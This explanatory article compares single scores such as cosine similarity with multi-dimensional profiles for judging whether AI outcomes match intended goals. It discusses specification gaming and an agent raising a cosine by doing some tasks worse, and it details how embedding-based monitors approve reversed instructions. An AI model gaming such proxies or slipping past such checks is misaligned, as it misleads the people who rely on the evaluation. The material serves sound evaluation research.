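# Single scores and multi-dimensional measures for comparing AI outcomes with intended goals

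## Goals, outcomes and measures of agreement

People who build, buy or regulate an AI system need to know how closely its outcome matches the intended goal. The intended goal is what the people responsible for the system want it to bring about, whether or not they have written it down in full. The outcome is what the system actually brought about, including side effects. Some evaluators compare the two using a scalar metric, which gives one number for the whole comparison. Others score each relevant aspect separately and keep the list of scores, called a profile.

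The choice of measure matters in practice. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) now shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. Most benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as editing files or issuing refunds, report only the share of tasks passed. A coding agent that fails a task through a small syntax error therefore gets the same score as one that fails it by deleting a whole branch of a project's code.

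### The goal, the written objective and the outcome

Designers cannot train a system directly on an intended goal, so they usually write an objective, such as a reward function, a set of tests or an instruction. A measurable objective that takes the place of the intended goal is a proxy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of social media, where designers wanted to help users find valuable content but used engagement time as the objective. The systems learned that angry and controversial posts keep people scrolling, so the outcome met the proxy but not the goal. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, which they define as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points to a database of more than 70 examples.

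Researchers use several sets of terms to distinguish what a designer intended from what the designer implemented. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls these the ideal specification and the design specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds a "revealed objective", the objective that best describes what actually happens. The extra term is useful because the designer may write the wrong objective, or the system may learn to pursue something other than a good one. A bad outcome does not by itself show which happened, and an evaluator who checks the outcome only against the written objective cannot detect an error in that objective.

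Instructions often leave out necessary requirements. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so an agent that follows the request exactly charges customers twice. In 100 real coding sessions between users and agents, 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary, and an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself.

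The same researchers then built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements, of which the opening instruction covers at most two. The success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they got the partial instruction instead of the full one; GPT-5.6-Sol's fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. Because the researchers built this gap into every task, the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often agents face such gaps in ordinary work. The 56% figure is better evidence of that, though it comes only from software projects.

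### The clinic example

An invented case will serve for comparing measures. An agent moves a clinic's patient records from an old computer system to a new one. The clinic cares about five dimensions, a dimension being one separately describable aspect of the outcome:

- completeness: whether every record arrived
- accuracy: whether the records match the originals
- punctuality: whether the move finished on time
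- cost: whether it stayed within budget
- confidentiality: whether the records stayed closed to people with no right to read them

Evaluators score each of the five dimensions from 0 to 1, where 1 means the result was fully what the clinic wanted. A high score on cost therefore means a low bill. The goal is a score of 1 on all five.

| Dimension | Goal | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
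| Completeness | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Punctuality | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cost | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Confidentiality | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In outcome A, the migration went perfectly, except that the agent leaked the records. In outcome B, every part of the result fell slightly short of the goal. In outcome C, every part was poor.

B scores higher than C on all five measures, which is called Pareto dominance. A does not dominate C, because C scored slightly higher on confidentiality. Whether the clinic should prefer A or B depends on how much a leak matters to it, which the five scores do not measure. The scores also depend on decisions about how to define them. A completeness score of 0.8 could mean that four in five records arrived, but it is much less obvious what 0.8 means for confidentiality, and someone has to decide that before the score can be interpreted.

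### Three forms of comparison

In the table above, the goal and the outcome are each a list of scores. A list of numbers in a fixed order is a vector, and two arithmetic operations on vectors recur in this subject. Suppose a manager wants 3 reports and 4 summaries, and an agent delivers 2 reports and 1 summary. The goal is the vector (3, 4) and the outcome is (2, 1). We can draw each as an arrow from the bottom-left corner of some graph paper, so that (3, 4) ends three squares across and four up.

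The length of a vector, drawn as an arrow, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For (3, 4) this is √(9 + 16) = 5. The dot product of two vectors is found by multiplying the entries that share a position and adding the results. If the goal is (3, 4) and the agent delivers (2, 1), the dot product is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If the agent delivers (4, 2), twice as much of everything, the dot product is 20. The dot product therefore depends on how much the agent delivers as well as the mix. Cosine similarity, the most common scalar metric for vectors, divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on direction. The same calculations work in five dimensions, with five terms in each sum instead of two.

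A measure can also compare two lists entry by entry. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values a language model states with the values its actions express. Each list has ten entries, one per value, and each entry is −1, 0 or +1. The distance between the lists is the sum of the ten absolute differences divided by 20, the largest possible sum. A model that states +1 on one value but acts at −1 on it, and matches on the other nine, gets 2/20 = 0.1. A model that is off by 1 on two values and matches on the other eight gets the same result. The procedure also enters 0 when a value is absent, so the lists don't distinguish an absent value from a neutral stance on it.

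The goal in such a list need not be the highest score on every scale. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) mentions a method by Guo and colleagues in which a person asks a language model for specific scores, for example 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty.

A second form treats the goal as a function that assigns a value to every possible state, a state being a full description of how things stand: which records sit where, who can open them, what the bill came to. Kierans and colleagues define goals in this spirit, as preferences over states of the world. The function can be very coarse. Liu and colleagues write each requirement as a function that returns 1 if a state meets it and 0 if not, then multiply the results, so that a state meeting four requirements out of five is worth 0. (They report the fraction met as well, which for the same state is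 0.8.)

Agreement between outcomes and goals can also be a matter of degree. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the usual way of training language models on human preferences. This method assumes an unknown "ground truth reward" that gives every answer to a prompt a value between −1 and 1. Nobody can write that function down, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on people's choices between answers and use its scores as a proxy. One way to compare the two functions is the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs where both rank the same answer higher.

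If the number of states is finite, a function is a list with one value per state, and vector arithmetic applies to it. But each entry now stands for a whole outcome. In the clinic's case, the list of scores has five entries and is used to compare the goal with one migration that took place. The function has an entry for every way the migration could have ended, including A, B and C, and is used to compare the goal with a proxy. A proxy that rewards moving records by the deadline gives A the highest score, though the clinic's function might give it the lowest. This comparison covers outcomes that have not happened, which a developer needs before training starts. But the clinic's function exists only in part, in the minds of several people who may disagree.

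Texts are the third form, and probably the most convenient, because the goal is often given as an instruction and the system often answers with a report, so the two can be compared directly. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the comparison methods from counting shared words, to trained models that estimate similarity of meaning, to language models prompted to act as judges. Many of the similarity methods use embeddings, which are vectors that a trained model assigns to texts so that texts with related content lie close together.

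*SEPM* (2026), which concerns groups of cooperating agents, combines two of these approaches. It computes divergence from the similarity between the texts of an agent's current and assigned goals and from a consistency score between 0 and 1 that a language model assigns. The method realigns the agent's goal whenever the divergence exceeds 0.35.

A text comparison covers only what the texts describe. If the clinic's agent reports "all records moved on schedule" and leaves out the leak, comparing that report with the instruction assesses the agent's description of the outcome, not the outcome itself.

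### Three uses of a measure

The clinic could use its scores to rank several agents and buy the best one, or to decide whether to approve a particular migration before the old system is shut down. A developer could use the same scores as a training target for the next version of the agent. These uses have different requirements, so a measure that works for one can fail for another.

In the theory of educational and psychological testing, validity is a property of how people interpret or use a score, not of the instrument alone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes this principle from Kane and applies it to machine learning. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that grade other models' work, where validity belongs to the judge together with the rule that uses its score. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes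 the corresponding mistake of treating accurate observations made for one purpose as evidence for a different claim.

Ranking tolerates errors in single verdicts better than any other use, because random errors tend to cancel when an evaluator adds up many verdicts. A mediocre judge of single answers can therefore still put systems in roughly the right order. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five language-model judges with human votes on nine systems. On single verdicts, the median kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.217, where 1 is perfect. On the ranking of the systems, the median Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings pair by pair, was 0.667. That corresponds to about six of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

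The two statistics use different scales, and neither reached the threshold the study had set in advance (0.6 and 0.8). Still, a kappa of 0.217 would be a poor basis for accepting or rejecting any one answer, while the ranking is wrong in about one pair out of six. Ranking also gets harder when the systems are closer in performance. In *GAUGE* (2026), four judges' rankings of 25 agents correlated at 0.84 or better with a ranking by automatically checked success, but the judges did much worse on pairs of nearly equal agents, which are the pairs a buyer is most likely to choose between.

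Approving a single outcome requires a score that is correct for that case and meaningful on an absolute scale, since the best of three migrations may still be unacceptable. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that a majority vote of several judges does not guarantee a reliable verdict on an individual item. They pay special attention to items on which the panel largely agrees on the wrong verdict. Even an outcome that correctly passes a test may not be approved. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that project maintainers would decline to merge half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark.

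A score used as a training target needs to separate the answers a model is likely to give, as well as rank them correctly. Training moves the model towards higher-scoring answers, so if its likely answers all score nearly the same, the scores give it little push. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, scored on the scale from −1 to 1. Scores of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.25. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 put the answers in the same correct order, but their variance is 10,000 times smaller.

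Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the reward by a given amount, and this bound grows with the inverse cube root of the variance. Other things equal, the second pair of scores raises the bound about 22-fold. They also prove that training with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be arbitrarily slow, and can do worse than training with a far less accurate one. The second proof covers only a simplified kind of model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters are consistent with this result.

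When a model is trained to score well on a measure, the measure also tends to stop reflecting the goal it stood for (Goodhart's law). Gehrmann notes that when researchers trained text generators on word-overlap scores, the models produced disfluent text that scored well.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested one score in two of these roles in *RewardBench 2*. They scored 113 reward models on a benchmark, then had each one pick the best of 16 candidate answers to a range of test questions. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks. When they used 17 reward models to train a language model, the score predicted the results much less well. Low scores roughly identified the worst reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Some of the highest-scoring models barely helped because they were built from a different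 base model than the one being trained.

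## What cosine similarity measures

For a goal g and an outcome o with n entries each, the formula for cosine similarity is

cos(g, o) = (g₁o₁ + g₂o₂ + … + gₙoₙ) / (‖g‖ × ‖o‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If no entry is negative, the cosine cannot fall below 0.

For the manager who wanted 3 reports and 4 summaries and got 2 reports and 1 summary, the cosine is 10 / (5 × √5) = 0.894. It is the same if the agent delivers 4 reports and 2 summaries, because the dot product and the outcome's length both double.

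### One product per dimension

The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension. Each term is the goal's entry times the outcome's entry, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. In the manager's case, reports account for 60% of the total and summaries for 40%.

*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) splits the cosine similarity of two words into one term per axis. It uses word vectors with 300 entries and rotates the axes so that many of them have a recognisable theme. The cosine similarity of "ultraviolet" and "light" is 0.485, and one axis, related to the spectrum, contributes 0.296 of that. With a different rotation, the total is the same, but no axis contributes nearly as much and the axes have no clear meaning, so the terms don't show what the words have in common.

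The clinic example's dimensions are named from the start, so an evaluator can see what each one contributes to the cosine. The goal is 1 on all five dimensions, so its length is √5. Outcome A, the perfect migration with a leak, has a length of 2. Its four successful dimensions contribute 1 / (2√5) ≈ 0.224 each and confidentiality contributes 0, for a cosine of 0.894. In outcomes B (0.8 on every dimension) and C (0.2 on every dimension), each dimension contributes 0.2, so both have a cosine of exactly 1.

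The mean scores are 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. Cosine gives C a perfect score although the migration was poor, and its 0.894 for A indicates close agreement although A leaked all the patient records. The leak lowers A's cosine by only about a tenth because it also shortens A's vector, and dividing by a smaller length raises the other four terms. Anyone who sees only the 0.894 can't tell which dimension failed, or whether several fell a little short.

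When the goal is the same on every dimension, the formula simplifies to

cos = 1 / √(1 + (s/m)²)

where m is the mean of the outcome's scores and s is their standard deviation. For A, m is 0.8 and s is 0.4, which again gives 0.894. For a goal like the clinic's, then, cosine measures only how even the scores are.

An improvement can therefore lower the cosine. Suppose the agent behind outcome C gets better at everything except confidentiality, and the scores become 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. The new outcome Pareto-dominates C, but its cosine is 0.934, down from 1. If a developer used this cosine as a training target and the agent could not improve on confidentiality, the agent could raise the cosine by doing the other four things worse.

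### Dilution

The effect of a complete failure on the cosine shrinks as the list of dimensions grows. Suppose there are n dimensions, the goal is 1 on all of them, and the outcome is 1 on all but one, where it is 0. The dot product is n − 1, and the lengths are √n and √(n − 1), so

cos = (n − 1) / √(n(n − 1)) = √((n − 1)/n)

The cosine similarity is 0.894 for five dimensions, 0.975 for 20 and 0.995 for 100. The mean has the same weakness, but it falls about twice as far, to 0.95 for 20 dimensions and 0.99 for 100.

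If an outcome fails completely on k of n dimensions, the cosine is √((n − k)/n). An evaluator who accepts any outcome with a cosine of at least 0.9 would accept one that fails completely on 19 of 100 dimensions.

The number of dimensions depends partly on how the clinic chooses to count them. If it splits each of its other four dimensions into four sub-scores, the list has 17 entries, and A's cosine rises to 0.970 without any change in the migration. So cosines from long and short checklists are not comparable, and a vendor who wants a high score has a reason to add items that the system is sure to pass.

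### Units and zero points

If the clinic scores confidentiality from 0 to 10 and everything else from 0 to 1, the goal becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 10), with a length of √104, and A remains (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The cosine falls from 0.894 to 4 / (2 × √104) = 0.196.

Multiplying a dimension's scores by ten multiplies its product in the dot product, and its squares in both lengths, by 100. This implicitly gives the dimension a weight of 100. If confidentiality has a weight of w, A's cosine is 2/√(4 + w), so an evaluator can move it anywhere between 0 and 1 by choosing the scale. No choice of scale can separate B from C, because each is the goal multiplied by a constant and so keeps a cosine of 1.

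Psychologists ran into this problem early, because they often compare people by their scores on several tests. Cronbach and Gleser (1953), in *Assessing similarity between profiles*, warned that the units in a profile are generally not comparable, and that a similarity index should be treated as a relative measure, not an absolute one. They also argued that calling two profiles similar makes sense only with respect to specified dimensions.

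A common remedy is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation across many outcomes. This gives every evaluator the same rule, but the weights then depend on how much agents differ rather than on what the clinic cares about. If some agents leak everything and others leak nothing, confidentiality has a large standard deviation, so it gets less weight.

Cosine similarity also depends on where the scale puts zero. Suppose the clinic scores everything from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6 and 0.2 becomes −0.6. A's cosine is now 0.6 and B's is still 1, but C's drops from 1 to −1, from complete agreement with the goal to complete opposition, even though the migration is the same. If zero marks a real boundary, such as the line between helping and harming the clinic, the sign of the cosine at least has a meaning, but few scoring schemes have such a boundary by default.

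### Correlation and distance

The Pearson correlation between two vectors is the cosine between them after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries (van Dongen and Enright, 2012, *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*). Multiplying all of an outcome's scores by a positive constant changes neither measure, but adding a constant to all of them can change the cosine while leaving the correlation the same.

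If the goal is (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) and the outcome is (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), their correlation is 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.959, even though the outcome is 0.6 too low on every dimension. In the clinic's case, correlation is undefined because subtracting the mean from five identical scores leaves only zeros.

Cronbach and Gleser distinguish three features of a profile: its elevation (the mean), its scatter (how much the scores vary) and its shape (which scores are high and which are low). Correlation depends only on shape. Cosine also depends on the ratio of scatter to elevation, but not on elevation itself, which is the only difference between B and C.

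*A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* (Carlier, Karch and colleagues, 2024) collects 88 measures and applies them to people's ratings of their emotions, including ratings from couples who reported on six emotions several times a day. The researchers removed duplicates and measures that often failed to give a usable value, which left 43. Most of these fell into two groups, one based on differences between scores and one based on products. The researchers advise against using the Pearson correlation.

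They also describe a ceiling effect. Correlations of the raw ratings were high for every couple at every moment, because most people rate positive emotions above negative ones. This left almost no room to tell similar moments from dissimilar ones, so the researchers subtracted each emotion's average before comparing profiles. The same effect could easily occur with AI agents. If nearly every agent finishes on time and within budget, these shared successes raise all the cosines, and subtracting the average agent's score on each dimension would make the differences easier to see.

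Cosine is also closely related to ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos, so the two measures rank outcomes identically. Without that rescaling, distance depends on elevation as well, and it separates B from C:

| Measure | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.894 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance after rescaling both vectors to length 1 | 0.460 | 0 | 0 |
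| Ordinary distance | 1 | 0.447 | 1.789 |
| Average absolute gap | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Pearson correlation | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Some evaluators use 1 − cos as a distance, but van Dongen and Enright show that it can break the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This matters when people check a system in stages. Suppose the written instruction has a cosine of 0.9 with the intended goal, and the outcome has a cosine of 0.9 with the instruction. The outcome's cosine with the goal can then be as low as 0.62, which is a distance of 0.38, although the distances for the two stages add up to only 0.2. Angles do obey the rule. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so the outcome is at most about 52 degrees from the goal.

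### Other single scores for the same profiles

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* compares its lists of stated and enacted values using two scores, one of which is the normalised L1 distance, the sum of differences described earlier. Cosine similarity can differ between one complete reversal and two shifts of half that size, while the L1 distance is the same for both. For example, if a model states +1 on all ten values, acting at −1 on one of them gives a cosine of 0.8, and acting at 0 on two of them gives 0.894. The L1 distance is 0.1 in both cases.

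The other score is macro-F1, which treats −1, 0 and +1 as three unordered labels. For each label, an evaluator counts the values where the statement and the reply both have that label, doubles the count, and divides it by the number of times the label appears in the two lists combined. Macro-F1 is the average of the three results, so a rare label has as much weight as a common one. Because the labels are unordered, a change from +1 to 0 is the same mismatch as a change from +1 to −1.

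The two scores give different impressions of the same replies. When GPT-4o answered immediately, its average L1 distance was 0.1685, which sounds like fairly close agreement, but its macro-F1 was 0.4511, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. When the model reasoned before answering, both scores got slightly worse, to 0.1785 and 0.4219.

The overall figure also does not show the large differences between values. GPT-4o often endorsed benevolence and self-direction, but its replies matched those statements little better than random labels would. The match was closer for achievement and tradition. A single cosine, L1 or F1 score for the whole list would not show these differences either.

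### Vectors that a model has learned

People chose the axes and scales in the clinic's profile, so they can at least argue about them. When a vector comes from a trained model, training determines the scales, possibly arbitrarily.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed this for a type of model used in recommender systems. The model assigns a vector to every user and every item, such as a film, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. For example, if film P has the vector (1, 1), film Q has (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1), the model predicts 3 for P and 1 for Q. The cosine similarity between the two films' vectors is 0.

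If we multiply the first entry of every film by 3 and divide the first entry of every user by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine of the two films is now 0.8. If we instead divide the films' first entries by 3 and multiply the users' by 3, the cosine is −0.8. All these versions give the same predictions, so we can't tell from the data whether the films are similar.

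Whether training leaves this freedom depends on the penalty that developers add to stop the model from fitting noise. One common penalty applies only to the product of the user and item vectors, which rescaling does not change, so the freedom remains. Steck and colleagues found that under this penalty, if the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one permitted rescaling gives every item a cosine of 0 with every other item, so that each item resembles only itself. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, using vectors of 50 entries, and got very different cosines from different reasonable rescalings. Penalizing the user and item vectors separately removes the freedom and gives unique cosines, but the researchers leave open whether those are the best measure of similarity.

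Their proofs cover only linear models. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) tested the same idea on two small neural networks that classify images. Cain transformed the vectors just before the final layer and adjusted that layer to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between images changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. Roughly eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. The experiment shows that networks can behave identically and have different cosines, but because Cain inserted the transformations by hand, it doesn't show how much cosines differ between ordinary training runs.

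*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result of Steck and colleagues but blames the training method. If developers force the item vectors to have length 1 during training, they can't rescale an axis freely, because that would change the vectors' lengths. Many modern embedding models are trained this way. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't fix the problem, because the arbitrary scales have already affected their directions. Bouhsine's proof overlooks special cases in which stretching one axis and shrinking another cancel out, but the argument holds when there are many items pointing in varied directions.

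This addresses the objection that cosine similarity is arbitrary, but even a uniquely determined cosine may be hard to interpret. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one text-embedding model and 0.189 with another.

The way researchers build a vector can also determine its cosine similarity to other vectors. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) worked on activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They built a vector for each of 21 organisational values, including innovation, integrity and confidentiality, by averaging the model's internal numbers over responses that complied with the value and subtracting the average over responses that violated it.

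The 21 vectors were nearly identical, with a mean cosine over all 210 pairs of 0.94, 0.91 and 0.94 in the three models tested. The models still distinguished innovation from integrity. Before any steering, they complied with integrity in more than 92% of relevant scenarios and with innovation in only 33 to 39%. The researchers attribute the overlap between vectors to their method, because each pair of responses followed or violated all the values relevant to a scenario at once, and the same pair could serve for several values. The vectors therefore mostly captured a general difference between compliance and violation.

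When the researchers instead left out one value at a time from the instructions, the mean absolute cosine fell to 0.09, 0.10 and 0.45 in the three models. They used absolute values because positive and negative cosines can cancel out, and in one model the ordinary mean was −0.005. But even the new vectors did not give separate control over each value. In two of the three models, steering towards a value reduced compliance with it on average. A low cosine between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that a developer can change one behaviour without affecting the other.

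### When cosine is the right tool

Cosine similarity suits cases where only proportions matter and the axes have units that someone can justify. Suppose a clinic wants an agent to divide its time between billing, appointments and prescriptions in the ratio 1:2:3, and the total hours depend on how many patients call. All three entries are in hours, so no one has to choose a scale, and a busy week with the right proportions should score the same as a quiet one. Cosine similarity also suits word counts, because long and short articles on the same subject use words in similar proportions and the difference in length is usually irrelevant. It can also suit reward functions, since doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best.

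If the amount also matters, an evaluator can report the outcome's length divided by the goal's length alongside the cosine. For the clinic, this ratio is 0.894 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, so it separates B from C, which have the same cosine. Multiplying the ratio by the cosine gives the mean scores again (0.8, 0.8 and 0.2), with A and B tied.

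## Embedding similarity as a check on meaning

Developers often use the cosine between two embeddings to check whether two texts mean the same thing. The check has four steps:

1. Convert the instruction or reference answer into a vector with an embedding model, also called an encoder.
2. Convert the system's output into a vector with the same encoder.
3. Compute the cosine of the two vectors.
4. Accept the output if the cosine reaches a fixed threshold.

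Cosine similarity is the most common way to compare sentence embeddings, according to *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). LlamaIndex and LangChain, two toolkits for building applications on language models, include tools with default similarity thresholds. LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*, which grades a model's answer against a reference answer, uses 0.8. LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter* treats two documents as redundant at 0.95 and drops one. Promptfoo's *Similarity (embeddings)*, a check for testing such applications, uses 0.8 in its example.

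The LlamaIndex documentation includes a case where the check fails. The answer "The sky is yellow" has a cosine similarity of 0.918 to the reference "The sky is blue", so it passes the example's threshold of 0.6 and would also pass at 0.8. According to the documentation, a high score does not make an answer correct, because the score mainly captures relevance. In another example, a reply that there is not enough context to answer scores 0.722 and fails at 0.8, so the check can catch an answer that doesn't address the question.

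The same cosine can mean different things with different encoders, so one default threshold cannot suit them all. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) looked at sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated between 0 and 0.2 out of 1. Most encoders gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but encoders in the E5 family gave them cosines between 0.6 and 1. With an E5 encoder, a threshold of 0.6 would accept pairs that people consider almost unrelated.

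### Why a reversal can score higher than a restatement

Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, but restating it changes most of the words. For example, "do not encrypt the patient records" adds two words to "encrypt the patient records", so the sentences share four of their six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67. "Make everyone's medical files unreadable to outsiders" asks for much the same thing as the original instruction, but the overlap is 0. Frias (2026) measured overlap this way in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* and got about 0.72 for typical reversals and 0.06 for complete restatements. An encoder that responds mainly to wording will place the reversal closer than the restatement to the original.

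*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the way encoders learn what words mean from the words around them. Opposites such as "withhold" and "administer" appear in much the same contexts, so this method does little to separate them.

Embedding similarity can rate a negated sentence as closer to the original than one that roughly keeps its meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) tests a sentence from US government documents stating that funding "may be available" for certain grants. Adding "very well" after "may" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while adding "not" gave 0.98.

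Cao tested this more systematically on ten encoders, using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the encoder placed that sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases. For pairs rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in 77.25% of cases. So negating a sentence does change its embedding, but only about as much as a difference in content that people consider moderate. For a clinic that wants its records kept private, the difference between "share" and "do not share" is larger than that.

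### The audit

Frias separated the effect of wording from the effect of meaning with a two-by-two design. Each original text has four variants, which either keep or reverse its decision and have either high or low word overlap with it. An invented set for "Encrypt the patient records before transfer" might look like this:

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Encrypt the patient records before the transfer | Make everyone's medical files unreadable to outsiders, then send them |
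| Opposite decision | Do not encrypt the patient records before transfer | Send everyone's medical files as plain text |

Frias used 10 original texts for each of two tasks, deciding whether two hypotheses are the same and deciding whether a constraint survives a rewrite. This gives 10 pairs per cell in each task, or 80 in total. Nine encoder configurations, based on seven models, scored the pairs.

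One of the statistics is AUROC, the probability that a random same-decision pair has a higher cosine than a random opposite-decision pair. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing and 0 if the order is always wrong.

People who write test cases without controlling for wording tend to produce reversals with high word overlap and restatements with low word overlap. When Frias used only these two kinds of pairs, the AUROC for separating restatements from reversals was 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. When he compared pairs with similar overlap, it ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. All nine configurations separated high-overlap from low-overlap pairs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975.

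A working check also needs a threshold, and Frias tested five, from 0.30 to 0.95, that he had found in real software or vendors' advice. He measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of same-decision pairs accepted and the share of opposite-decision pairs rejected. A check that accepts everything scores 0.5. Across all 90 combinations of encoder, threshold and task, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. One reason is that no single threshold suits both high-overlap and low-overlap pairs, whose best thresholds differed by a median of 0.264.

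Frias also audited a deployed "drift guard", which is supposed to raise an alarm when a rewrite changes what an instruction means. The guard raised an alarm when the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. One changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug, and the cosine similarity was 0.9608.

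The lowest cosine among the 56 was 0.832, well above the alarm threshold. None of the 15 faithful rewrites triggered the alarm either, so balanced accuracy was exactly 0.5. The result of 0 out of 56 is therefore partly due to a badly placed threshold, but moving it would not have helped much. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58.

The guard's encoder did worst when "must" became "should" (AUROC 0 in one set of texts and 0.125 in another) and when a quantity or unit changed (0.160 and 0.067). In those cases, the altered instruction nearly always scored closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did. On negation, the encoder was close to chance (0.433 and 0.442).

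At default settings, and depending on the encoder, the LlamaIndex grader accepted 42.5 to 85% of wrong answers, and in 20 to 90% of cases the LangChain filter dropped a document that disagreed with another one. Frias looked at the test suites of four such components and found no test case in which two texts had similar wording but opposite decisions.

### Attempts at repair

Frias tried three repairs on the drift guard's original test texts and on a second set written separately. One was to switch to an encoder that had done well on the matched pairs. Another was to combine cosine with word overlap in a single formula. The third was to replace cosine with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to recognise whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. A score of 0.5 is chance in every case:

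| Repair | Original texts | Separately written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine combined with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| NLI model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias had predicted that the second repair would work. In the original texts, faithful rewrites overlapped less with the instruction on average than harmful ones did, so overlap helped distinguish them. In the second set, the overlap of faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and overlap no longer helped. A team that tested the repair only on its own texts would probably have adopted it.

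Other researchers have tried to improve the embeddings instead. Truong and colleagues further trained an encoder on synthetic examples of negation and hedging, after which it did much better on negation benchmarks and about as well as before on general ones. Cao kept the encoder unchanged, measured how much each embedding dimension helps cosine similarity place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation, and gave the helpful dimensions more weight. This also improved the handling of negation. Cao applies the weights only to tasks where negation matters, because searching for documents on a topic needs a different weighting.

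Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, trained an encoder to detect small factual changes, such as a study of magnesium becoming a study of beryllium. Each of 8,327 test cases had an original text, a near-copy with one altered fact, and a rewrite that kept all the facts. Before training, the encoder placed the faithful rewrite closer to the original than the altered copy in 0.42% of cases. After training, it did so in 29.37%, a large improvement, but it was still wrong most of the time.

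The training also reduced the correlation between experts' ratings of factual consistency and the cosine similarity of summary and article, from 0.206 to 0.020 on a separate set of news summaries. Adeola's likely explanation is that the new encoder penalises missing facts, while a summary is supposed to leave things out. Whether an omission is an error depends on what someone wants the text for, which is not part of an encoder's input.

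### How much the encoders can distinguish

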